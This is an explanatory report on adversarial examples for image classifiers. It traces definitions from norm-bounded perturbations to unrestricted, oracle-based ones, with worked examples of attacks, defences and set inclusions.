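# Generative adversarial examples: definitions beyond small perturbations and the oracle problem

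## What is an adversarial example, and why was it first defined by a small change?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. A typical one is a photograph with a faint pattern added to it. The photograph looks the same to a person, but an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, now gives the wrong name. Early research on image classifiers concentrated on small changes like this to existing pictures. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) dropped the requirement of a small change. They made pictures from scratch with a generative model, a program that produces new images, and counted any picture that people labelled one way and the classifier another. They called these pictures generative adversarial examples in early drafts, and later unrestricted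 adversarial examples.

### Classifiers, labels and test sets

A digital image is a list of numbers. In a greyscale image, each number gives the brightness of one pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. A classifier f is a function that takes such a list and returns one of K labels, which are the names of classes, such as "7" or "lion". Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into K numbers that add up to 1, which researchers treat as probabilities. It then returns the label of the class with the largest number. f returns a label even for an image that shows nothing recognizable, such as television static.

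Researchers set the network's weights by training it on labelled images. They hold back some of the labelled images as a test set, and the classifier's accuracy is the share of test images for which its output matches the attached label. Three datasets are common in this field. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

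### Measuring a change

Calling a change small requires a way to measure the distance between two images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three measures in common use, called norms. The l0 norm counts how many pixels differ. The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The l∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel, regardless of how many others change.

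Take an image of only four pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4), and two altered versions of it.

| Image | Pixels | Change from x | l0 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5) | (0, 0, +0.2, +0.1) | 2 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| B | (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) | (+0.1, −0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | 4 | 0.20 | 0.1 |

The images within a distance ε (epsilon) of x form a perturbation ball around x. Which images it contains depends on the norm. An l∞ ball with ε = 0.1 includes B but not A, while a ball that allows at most two altered pixels includes A but not B.

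In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that an l2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel of a photograph by the full 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. None of these norms measures what people notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the example of sliding a picture sideways by one pixel, which is a large change under all of them but which hardly anyone would spot.

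### The finding of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked how much a correctly classified image must change before a network mislabels it. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the change r with the smallest l2 norm such that the network f assigns that label to x + r and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine that balanced keeping r small against reducing the network's error on the wrong label.

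It worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, classify photographs of various things as "ostrich" by changing the images in ways that are hard to see. On MNIST, random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left the classifier right about half the time, whereas adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images, which is evidence against the idea that each network just has its own accidental flaws. The weakness persists in current models that process images and text together, as an attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows.

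### How many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that can be illustrated with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights for the four-pixel image x are w = (2, −1, −1, 1), and the classifier returns "7" if the total is positive and "3" if it is negative. The total for x is 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.4 = −0.4, so the label is "3".

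Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1. The attacker raises the score most by increasing every pixel with a positive weight and decreasing every pixel with a negative one, each by 0.1. This gives image B in the table, which has a score of 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = +0.1 and is labelled "7". Image A is further from x under both l2 and l∞, but its score is −0.5 and it remains a "3". The label changes for B because each small change has the same sign as its pixel's weight.

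In general, if there are n pixels and the weights have average size m, the attacker can shift the score by ε × m × n. In the example this is 0.1 × 1.25 × 4 = 0.5. With the same ε and m, the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit allow a shift of 98, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1. If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the contributions would cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would be about 3.5, which largely explains why random noise is so much weaker. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the aligned change on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. The change is visible, but they argued that it is fair on MNIST, where each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink and people still read the altered digits without difficulty.

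A neural network is not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that it is close enough to linear for the same trick to work, with the gradient in place of the weights. Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the output of a network with weights θ departs from the label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a change would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in that direction:

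x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This takes a single gradient calculation. On MNIST it gave one type of neural network an error rate of 89.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size. After each repetition, it projects the image back into the perturbation ball, which for the l∞ norm means limiting each pixel's change to at most ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD became a standard test.

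### Why researchers kept the change small

Adversarial examples were first defined by a small change partly for historical reasons. The 2013 result was startling because the two pictures looked alike, and Gilmer and colleagues trace the field's attention to small perturbations back to it. Limiting the size of the change also had two practical advantages.

One reason to define adversarial examples by a small change is that it gives a computer a precise problem to work on. The open-ended search for an image that the classifier gets wrong becomes a search for the change δ, of norm at most ε, that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) largest. Researchers who use the same norm and ε can then compare their results. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defends the bound for this reason, while conceding that it is a poor match for real threats. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or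 service whose attacker would need an undetectable change and found no compelling case; for example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

A small change is also convenient because it lets researchers reuse the original image's label. Every attack formula above contains y, which is supposed to be the true label of the altered image, but researchers copy it from the original without checking what the altered image shows. Szegedy and colleagues stated the premise that a small perturbation cannot change the category of the object. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced a public leaderboard for attack-resistant classifiers, uses values of ε at which the true label should stay the same. Goodfellow and colleagues described this practice as replacing the human labeller with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

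Small changes let altered images keep their original labels, which avoids a great deal of labelling by hand. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a training run that alters each of them afresh on 100 passes produces six million new images that nobody has to label. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no bound on the change. Human judges would have to examine every submitted image, so the proposal capped each team at ten attacks a day.

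The rest of this report examines whether copying the original input's label is as safe as it seems, and who or what can supply a true label when there is no nearby original to copy from.

### Defences built on the ball

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. At each training step the researcher attacks the current network, usually with PGD, and then trains it to give the altered images the same labels as the originals. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing the weights θ that minimise the average, over images, of the highest loss that any change within the ball can cause. Their best CIFAR-10 network in 2017 kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at an l∞ limit of 8/255. On unaltered images it scores 93.6%, lower than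 the 99.5% of the best classifier trained without attacks. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that adversarial training makes a classifier's labels stable only under norm-bounded changes to natural images.

A network that survives every known attack may still fall to the next one. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work found weaker than first reported. Certified defences replace the trial by attack with a proof that f returns the same label everywhere in a ball around a given image. In randomized smoothing, the method that Cohen and colleagues analyse, one adds random noise to the image many times and returns the class that f gives most often. If the top class comes up with probability at least p₁ and every other class with probability at most p₂, then no change with an l2 norm below

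R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius R is about 0.64. On ImageNet this gave a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. In practice one has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds with very high probability and not with certainty.

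Another family of certified networks has a built-in cap on how fast the output can change as the image changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a network produces its certificate in a single pass, and *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to networks with billions of weights. All these proofs show only that f assigns the same label throughout the ball. The claim that this label is correct throughout the ball still depends on copying the original image's label to every point in it.

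### Models that make new images

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers z, the latent code, into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and scores each one to tell them apart. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two kinds better and the generator to produce images that the discriminator scores as real. A class-conditional generator g(z, y) also takes a requested class y, so one can request a "7" and vary z to get many different 7s. BigGAN, which Reznik and colleagues used, takes 128 random numbers and a setting for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and returns a 128-by-128-pixel colour image. The requested class is the image's intended label, which no person has yet confirmed by looking at the image.

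Diffusion models achieve the same result by removing noise. During training, random noise of varying strength is added to real images, and a network is trained to estimate the originals. Generating a new image starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. If the network also receives a class name or text description during training, it can later generate images that match a given class or description. Such images are already used in adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses up to 50 million synthetic images for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs of its own.

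## How can an adversarial example be defined without limiting the change?

The perturbation ball, which limits how much an image can change, stands in for a human judgement that the altered image still shows what the original showed. A definition without this limit has to include that judgement explicitly. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, argued that earlier definitions had overlooked the human judgement. They still limited the change but measured it differently, and two years later Song and colleagues removed the limit.

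### Writing the oracle into the definition

Most of the definitions that Wang and colleagues reviewed come down to two conditions. Starting from an image x, the attacker looks for an image x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and Δ(x, x′) < ε

Here Δ is the size of the change, usually under one of the norms. The definition doesn't use the true label. Suppose a few strokes of ink turn a 3 into an 8, and the classifier correctly changes its answer from "3" to "8". If the strokes are small enough under the chosen norm, the new image meets both conditions even though the classifier has made no mistake.

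To close this gap, Wang and colleagues add an oracle o, which they define as the process that decides the true label of every input in a given task. A different task has a different oracle, so a photograph of a dog in a car can have one true label for a task about animals and another for a task about vehicles. The oracle has finite knowledge, which presumably means that it is competent but not all-knowing. It is also noise-free, so it never mislabels an image by accident or gives the same image different labels at different times. Human annotators do both, but Wang and colleagues leave noisy oracles to later work.

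An oracle can be a test rather than a person. In one example, attackers modify malicious PDF files until a classifier passes them as harmless. To check that a modified file was still malicious, researchers opened it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer on which it could do no real harm, and recorded its behaviour. This oracle works well, but it is slow and uses a lot of computing power, which is why people use a classifier instead. In image classification, the oracle is usually a group of human annotators.

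Adding the condition o(x′) = o(x) rules out the 3 that became an 8. Wang and colleagues also change how to measure similarity. They argue that an oracle does not compare images pixel by pixel. Someone deciding whether a handwritten digit is a 0 pays no attention to the background. They therefore split the oracle's work into two steps: a function h extracts the features that matter for the task, and a simple rule then picks a class from those features. With d as the distance between two sets of features, x′ is an adversarial example if

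f(x′) ≠ f(x), d(h(x), h(x′)) < δ, and o(x′) = o(x)

where δ is a small constant. Two images can differ in hundreds of background pixels and still be at distance zero, because h discards the background. The same holds outside vision: a spammer can add words in a font too small for a reader to notice, and a spam filter will still count them.

Using this definition, and under certain assumptions about continuity and distance, Wang and colleagues prove that a single unnecessary feature is enough to leave a classifier open to adversarial examples, however accurate it is on ordinary images. Suppose a digit classifier uses the shape of the ink, as a person does, but also the brightness of the background, which a person ignores. An attacker can vary the background until the classifier's answer changes, while the distance in the oracle's feature space stays at zero.

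The definition's weakness is that nobody can write down h for a human. Wang and colleagues cite neuroscience research in which the brain recognises objects in roughly these two steps, but they accept that a formula for the features is hard to obtain when the oracle is a human annotator. Most studies in effect use raw pixels as the features and a norm as d, which again limits adversarial examples to a ball around the original input.

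In the extreme case where h discarded everything about an image except its class, any two images of the same class would be at distance zero, so the condition on distance would add nothing. The definition would require only two images with the same true label and different outputs from f. The classifier must then be wrong about at least one of them, and one can call that image the adversarial example without referring to the other.

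### Any image on which classifier and oracle disagree

Song and colleagues define adversarial examples in this way, with no second image. Their definitions use three sets of images and two functions.

| Symbol | Meaning | For handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| I | All digital images under consideration | Every possible 28-by-28 grid of brightness values |
| O, a subset of I | The oracle domain: images to which the oracle assigns a label | The grids that a person would accept as digits |
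| T, a subset of O | A given set of images, normally the test set | The MNIST test digits |
| o: O → {1, …, K} | The oracle | A person who names the digit |
| f: I → {1, …, K} | The classifier under attack | A neural network |

They first restate the usual definition in these terms. The set of perturbation-based adversarial examples is

A_p = {x ∈ O : there is a t ∈ T with ‖x − t‖ ≤ ε and f(t) = o(t) = o(x) ≠ f(x)}

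The norm condition puts x in the perturbation ball around some test image t. The chain at the end sets three requirements: the classifier labels the test image correctly, f(t) = o(t); the change preserves the true label, o(t) = o(x); and the classifier labels the changed image incorrectly, o(x) ≠ f(x). The definition requires o(t) = o(x), but in practice researchers assume it when they copy the label of t to x.

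The set of unrestricted adversarial examples is

A_u = {x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x)}

This definition no longer uses a test image, a norm or ε, and A_p is a special case of it. Membership depends only on what the image shows and how f labels it, not on who made it, how they made it, or whether anyone meant to fool the classifier. An ordinary photograph that f mislabels is therefore a member.

Some earlier attacks also went beyond simple norm limits. Song and colleagues mention eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, geometric distortions, and changes in lighting, hue and saturation. Each of these attacks starts from a given image and allows a limited set of manipulations. Song and colleagues regard them all as special cases of their own framework.

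Their definitions also assume that f ≠ o. This must mean that f and o disagree on at least one image in O, because read literally it is trivially true: f is defined on all of I and o only on a smaller set. The assumption guarantees that A_u is not empty, but not that A_p is, since all of the classifier's mistakes might lie far from any test image that it gets right. It also leaves open how many mistakes there are and whether anyone could find them. The assumption is very safe for real classifiers. One of the networks that Song and colleagues attacked, an MNIST classifier with adversarial training, had an accuracy of 98.4% on unaltered digits, so the remaining 1.6% belonged to A_u before any attack.

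Song and colleagues use a stop sign to motivate the wider set. An attacker who works by perturbation can put graffiti or stickers on an existing sign. Another attacker could replace the sign with one manufactured to fool the classifier. The new sign might have a different font or a smaller size, but drivers would still recognise it as a stop sign. A photograph of it would probably lie far outside the perturbation ball of any photograph of the old sign, so it would not be in A_p. It is in A_u as long as people see a stop sign and the classifier labels it as something else. Song and colleagues conclude that every input that fools the classifier "without confusing humans" is a potential security threat.

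The example also shows how their definition differs from that of Wang and colleagues. Font and size do not matter for deciding whether something is a stop sign, so the old and new signs could be close together in the oracle's feature space. Wang and colleagues' definition might therefore admit the new sign too, but nobody could confirm this without knowing h. Applying the definition of A_u only requires asking people what the sign is.

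### Images with no true label

The classifier is defined on all of I because it returns a label for any grid of numbers, but a person can decline to give one. Most people would say that a patch of television static shows no digit, and the form Song and colleagues used to collect human labels had an "N/A" button for such cases. Wang and colleagues define their oracle on every input, which implies that static also has a true digit. There would then be no sensible way to say whether a classifier had labeled it correctly.

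The difference matters because it is easy to find meaningless images that a classifier labels with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm stores the highest-scoring image for each class, then repeatedly picks a stored image and changes it at random. If the network gives the changed image a higher score for some class than the image stored for that class, the changed image replaces it.

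They ran the search in two ways. One altered pixels individually and produced images resembling static. The other altered a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, and produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition. On MNIST, the pixel-by-pixel search took fewer than 50 generations to find, for every digit, unrecognisable images that the network labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. It was less successful on ImageNet, where after 20,000 generations the static-like images reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence over all classes was about 22%. The patterned images reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations.

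Nguyen and colleagues called these fooling images. They are as far from the test set as anything in A_u, and the network's behaviour is just as undesirable, but they are not adversarial examples under either of Song and colleagues' definitions. A fooling image lies outside O, so o(x) is undefined and cannot be compared with f(x), and the network is wrong to name any digit.

Adding a class can turn this into an ordinary mistake. Nguyen and colleagues collected fooling images, added them to the training set under a new label, "fooling images", and retrained the network. In the notation of A_u, the oracle now has K + 1 labels and can give the last one to anything meaningless. O grows to cover all of I, and a patch of static that the network calls a 7 becomes an unrestricted adversarial example. The MNIST networks learned to recognise the old fooling images, but the same search still found new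 ones, even after many rounds of retraining.

The boundary of O is not sharp, and some fooling images lie close to it. The pattern that the network labelled "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one it labelled "baseball" has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues observe that people would not name these objects unprompted, but that many of the labels begin to make sense once people know them. Whether such an image is in O therefore depends partly on how people are asked. Knowing how an image was produced does not settle the matter either. Users of the website PicBreeder had evolved images from the same kind of formula by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and both people and the network could recognise some of the results.

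### Realistic, or only recognisable?

Song and colleagues describe the oracle domain, O, in more than one way. In their paper, O should contain all images that look realistic to humans. On their conference poster, O is "the set of legitimate images". For the stop-sign argument, it is enough that people are not confused. These descriptions usually cover the same images, but they differ on some images in one of the team's own experiments.

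Song and colleagues asked why an attacker would not just use PGD with a larger ε. When they raised ε to 0.31, PGD fooled a certified MNIST classifier about as often as their own attack did. They then showed annotators an adversarial image next to a real one and asked which was synthetic. The annotators picked out the PGD images 92.9% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time, and Song and colleagues counted this against PGD. An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of their paper was unconvinced, and wrote that the altered images just looked like MNIST digits with a fuzzy background.

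Both observations can be correct, since a 7 on a fuzzy background is easy to read and obviously altered, and together they show the ambiguity. If O contains only realistic images, this 7 is not an adversarial example of any kind, even though everyone reads it as a 7 and the classifier does not. Requiring strict realism could also exclude the images that Song and colleagues generated, since annotators picked those out 76.8% of the time.

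In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) keep the condition o(x) ≠ f(x) but resolve the ambiguity by letting O contain every input with a recognisable class. A digit that looks obviously artificial counts as long as people can tell which digit it is. They measured realism separately, by showing people ten images and asking which was most likely to have come from a generator. A perfectly realistic image would not be picked 90% of the time. When the target was a classifier with certified robustness, about 50% of their untargeted adversarial images, those meant to cause any wrong label, were not picked.

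The wider domain is better for judging whether a classifier is safe. A self-driving car has to stop at a stop sign even if the lettering is peculiar, so an odd-looking adversarial example is still a case in which the car would fail. Realism matters when the attacker has to avoid suspicion, but it doesn't change the correct label. The drawback of the wider domain is that "recognisable" is a matter of degree, as the starfish pattern illustrates.

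Either way, the definition does not provide a method for finding adversarial examples. Dunn and colleagues point out that once an image is no longer close to a test image, no existing label can establish that the classifier is wrong.

### From "generative" to "unrestricted"

In the first version of their paper, from May 2018, Song and colleagues called the members of the wider set "generative adversarial examples" and wrote the set as A_g. The name came from their method of training a class-conditional generator and searching its output for images that the classifier got wrong. In the later version, they kept the definition but changed the name to "unrestricted adversarial examples" and the symbol to A_u.

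Song and colleagues explain in a footnote that they dropped the name "generative adversarial example" to emphasise the difference from AdvGAN, an attack that Chaowei Xiao and colleagues had published in January 2018. The old name would have described the output of both methods, since AdvGAN also uses a generative adversarial network. But AdvGAN makes small, norm-bounded changes to existing images, so each altered image can keep the original's label, while Song and colleagues had to ask people what their images showed.

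One peer reviewer of the paper by Song and colleagues thought it had little originality and named AdvGAN as an earlier paper with the same motivation. The reviewer also named DeepDGA, which generates domain names to evade a detector of malicious domains. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer accepted that AdvGAN was different but insisted that the revised paper explain how. Another reviewer welcomed the new definition as more reasonable than the old one, arguing that adversarial examples need not start from an existing sample.

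The new name fits better because the definition of A_u does not mention a generative model. A painter could produce a member of A_u, and so could a photographer who took enough pictures.

Brown and colleagues used the same name at about the same time, in their contest proposal of September 2018. They also allowed any input, however it was made, and their illustrations include small pixel changes, rotations and images found by trial and error. But their criteria were stricter in two ways. All the human judges must agree that the image unambiguously shows one of the two classes, a bird or a bicycle, and the classifier must choose the other class with high confidence. Song and colleagues took the majority vote of five people as the true label, so an image could still count if one of the five disagreed, but it would not count in the contest.

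### Narrower meanings of "unrestricted"

Later authors used "unrestricted" with other conditions. *AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) defines three classes of adversarial example, and its unrestricted class differs from A_u. An example in that class requires two latent codes, z and z*, within distance ε of each other. The images that a generator G produces from them, G(z) and G(z*), must have the same true label, and the classifier must be right about G(z) and wrong about G(z*). This is the definition of A_p with distance measured between latent codes instead of pixels.

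The wording reflects how Song and colleagues searched for adversarial examples, not how they defined them. Their attack starts from a random latent code and penalises moving far from it, so that different starting points lead to different adversarial images. The definition of A_u includes no such penalty. Turning the penalty into a requirement would also exclude images from regions where the classifier fails most completely. If a classifier gets every image in a large region of the latent space wrong, the codes in the middle of that region have no correctly classified neighbour within ε, so their images do not count as adversarial.

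*AT-GAN* introduces the term "non-constrained adversarial examples" for its third class. Here G* is a generator trained specifically for the attack, and the class consists of every output of G* on which the classifier and the oracle disagree:

A_n = {G*(z) : o(G*(z)) ≠ f(G*(z))}

Apart from the restriction to outputs of G*, this is the condition for A_u. The definitions do not imply the paper's claim that its three classes are nested, with perturbation-based examples inside unrestricted ones and unrestricted ones inside non-constrained ones. A photograph with a faint pattern added belongs to A_p, but G may have no latent code that produces exactly those pixels. Similarly, G* is a different network from G, so it may not be able to produce the same images.

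AT-GAN's training method also limits a change, even though its examples are called "non-constrained". It copies an ordinary generator and trains the copy to make images that the classifier mislabels, while keeping each image close, in l2 distance, to the one the original generator makes from the same latent code and class. The change is therefore measured from a generated image rather than a test image.

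Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, depart from A_u in a different direction. SCOOTER is a framework for testing whether people notice that an attacker has modified an image. Its authors found that benchmarks and competitions described unrestricted adversarial examples only informally, and they set out to give a definition whose conditions researchers can test. It starts with a reference image x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. The attacker turns x into x′ by a transformation that no norm limit on the pixels characterises. The result x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

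- The label that human annotators choose most often is the same for x and x′.
- The classifier gives x′ a different label from that one.
- People's average rating of how modified the image looks differs between x and x′ by at most a tolerance Δ, which the authors set at 0.2 in their own analysis.

The requirements on the reference image prevent an attacker from claiming trivial successes. If the classifier was already wrong about x, the attacker could submit x unchanged. If x had two acceptable labels, the attacker could push the classifier from one to the other and call it an error. These rules are sensible for comparing attacks, but under them an ordinary misclassified photograph, which belongs to A_u, is not an adversarial example.

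The condition on ratings compares x′ with the images it came from, not with an ideal of photographic realism. Many ImageNet photographs are old, with low resolution and uneven lighting, and can look strange to a modern viewer, so an adversarial image may look equally strange and still pass. The condition also works for cartoons or virtual-reality scenes, which don't look like photographs. The averages appear to be taken over both raters and images drawn from the source. If so, the condition tests an attack as a whole, and a few obviously altered images could pass along with many good ones.

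Fazlija and colleagues explicitly exclude images made from scratch, such as those of Song and colleagues, because they have no reference image. Their definition excludes the replacement stop sign for the same reason. It also excludes norm-bounded images, because the transformation must not be norm-bounded. Under this last rule, whether an image counts depends on how it was made. If PGD with a small ε and a recolouring tool happened to produce identical pixels, the recolouring tool's image would count but PGD's would not. The definition allows limits on a latent code, because they leave the changes to the pixels unrestricted.

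In effect, the SCOOTER definition restores a limit on the change, but bases it on human perception instead of a norm. Wang, Gao and Qi had also measured change as humans perceive it, but they ignored differences irrelevant to the class. An odd-coloured wall behind a dog would not count against an image under their definition, but it would under SCOOTER's if people thought someone had edited the photograph. None of the six published attacks in SCOOTER's human study met its standard.

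The table below applies the definitions to five images. The classifier mislabels the first four and assigns some class to the fifth, which is static. The entries for Song and colleagues' A_u are based on their statement that images in O look realistic.

| Image | A_p | A_u, Song and colleagues | Dunn and colleagues | A_n, *AT-GAN* | SCOOTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test photograph with a faint PGD pattern, within ε | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if G* can produce it | No |
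| Test photograph with a recoloured wall that nobody notices, beyond ε | No | Yes | Yes | Only if G* can produce it | Yes |
| Realistic stop sign made from scratch, far from any test image | No | Yes | Yes | Only if G* can produce it | No |
| Digit made from scratch, readable but obviously artificial | No | No | Yes | Unclear: *AT-GAN* requires a "legal" image | No |
| Television static | No | No | No | No | No |

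## In what sense are perturbation-based examples a special case?

Song and colleagues call their unrestricted adversarial examples a strict generalisation of the perturbation-based kind, meaning that A_u contains every member of A_p and has other members too. The inclusion follows from the definitions alone, but whether A_u has other members depends on the classifier and the test images.

### The inclusion

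An image x in O belongs to A_p if, for some test image t,

‖x − t‖ ≤ ε and f(t) = o(t) = o(x) ≠ f(x)

The chain ends with o(x) ≠ f(x), so the oracle and the classifier disagree about x. By definition, A_u contains every image in O on which they disagree, so every member of A_p is also in A_u.

The proof doesn't depend on the norm, the value of ε or the choice of test set. The inclusion would still hold if we measured distance by rotation angle or colour shift, or set ε very high, because A_u has only one condition and adding more can only remove images.

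Song and colleagues also show that their generator-based search can approximate PGD. This result concerns how to find adversarial examples, and perturbation-based examples are a special case even without it.

### When A_u is larger

An error x belongs to A_p when it lies in the ball around at least one test image that has the same true label as x and that the classifier labels correctly. So A_u is strictly larger than A_p exactly when some error x lies in no such ball.

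The assumption that f ≠ o does not guarantee that A_p and A_u differ. They would be the same set if every error were close to a correctly labelled test image of the same class.

With real classifiers this is very unlikely, and an ordinary test error is usually enough to rule it out. For a misclassified MNIST test digit to be in A_p, the test set would need a second digit of the same class, correctly classified, within ε of it. At the l∞ limit of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used, the two digits could differ by at most 0.25 at each of their 784 pixels. MNIST pixels are effectively either ink or blank, so two people would need to have drawn almost identical strokes.

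*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the related question of whether an original image that the classifier gets wrong should count as an adversarial example relative to a close neighbour that it gets right. Under the definition of A_p, the answer depends on whether the neighbour is in the test set, but under A_u the original is an adversarial example either way.

### An example on a line

Suppose an image is a single number from 0 to 10 and there are only two classes, A and B. The oracle labels everything below 5 as A and everything from 5 up as B. The classifier puts the boundary at 4 instead, so it returns A below 4 and B from 4 up, except in a pocket between 7.0 and 7.4, where it returns A. The test images are 2, 3.8, 5.2 and 9, and ε is 0.5. The classifier labels all four correctly, so its test accuracy is 100%.

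From 4 up to 5, the classifier returns B where the oracle's label is A, and in the pocket it returns A where the oracle's label is B. These two intervals make up A_u, which has a total length of 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. Finding A_p requires checking each ball.

| Test image | True label | Ball | Errors inside the ball | In A_p? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 1.5 to 2.5 | None | |
| 3.8 | A | 3.3 to 4.3 | 4 to 4.3, true label A | Yes |
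| 5.2 | B | 4.7 to 5.7 | 4.7 up to 5, true label A | No |
| 9 | B | 8.5 to 9.5 | None | |

A_p is the stretch from 4 to 4.3. Its length is 0.3, a little over a fifth of A_u.

The pocket and the errors between 4.3 and 4.7 are missing from A_p because no test image lies within 0.5 of them. The errors from 4.7 up to 5 are within 0.5 of the test image 5.2, but 5.2 is a B and they are As, so the condition o(t) = o(x) fails. Moving from 5.2 to 4.8 changes the correct answer, but the classifier still returns B. Researchers call this an invariance adversarial example. It belongs to A_u because that definition depends only on 4.8, which the oracle labels A and the classifier labels B.

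More test images would add some of the missing errors to A_p, but not all of them. A test image at 7.5, which the classifier labels correctly, would add the whole pocket. No test image could add the errors from 4.5 up to 5. These are As, and the classifier labels As correctly only below 4, so a ball of radius 0.5 around any correctly labelled A stops short of 4.5. A_p therefore misses the inside of a large region of error, however much test data there is.

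Raising ε to 1.9 makes A_p equal to A_u, although the classifier has not changed. The ball around 3.8 covers all the errors between 4 and 5, and the balls around 5.2 and 9 meet at 7.1 and cover the pocket between them. The two sets are equal only because the definition uses the oracle's label for every new image. The ball around 3.8 extends to 5.7, so a researcher who copied the label of 3.8 to everything in it would wrongly label the images from 5 to 5.7 as A.

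### What should the classifier's answer be compared with?

Many papers use definitions with fewer conditions than A_p, and for some of them the inclusion fails. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort these definitions by the label with which they compare the classifier's answer. All of them start from an image t and consider a nearby image x. In the notation of A_p, x is an adversarial example if:

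- **Prediction change:** f(x) ≠ f(t). The classifier gives x a different label from the one it gave t.
- **Corrupted instance:** f(x) ≠ o(t). The classifier's label for x differs from the true label of t. The name comes from treating x as a damaged copy of t, from which the classifier should recover the label of the original.
- **Error region:** f(x) ≠ o(x). The classifier's label for x differs from the true label of x.

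Diochnos and colleagues find the prediction-change definition in the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, and the corrupted-instance definition in the work of Mądry and colleagues on adversarial training. The error-region definition adds a distance limit to the condition for A_u.

The definitions coincide under two assumptions. Initial correctness means that the classifier is right about the starting image, f(t) = o(t). Truth proximity means that nearby images have the same true label, o(t) = o(x). If both hold, f(t), o(t) and o(x) are all the same label, so comparing f(x) with any of them gives the same result. Truth proximity alone makes the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree.

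The definition of A_p turns these two assumptions into conditions by requiring f(t) = o(t) = o(x). Every member of A_p is therefore an adversarial example under all three definitions. With only two classes, the converse is also true, so A_p contains exactly the images near a test image that are adversarial under all three definitions. This is because if f(x) is B and differs from f(t), o(t) and o(x), then those three labels must all be A.

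In the example on a line, initial correctness holds because the classifier gets all four test images right. Truth proximity fails at 5.2 because the ball around it contains As. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions both flag only the stretch from 4 to 4.3. The error-region definition also flags the errors from 4.7 up to 5.

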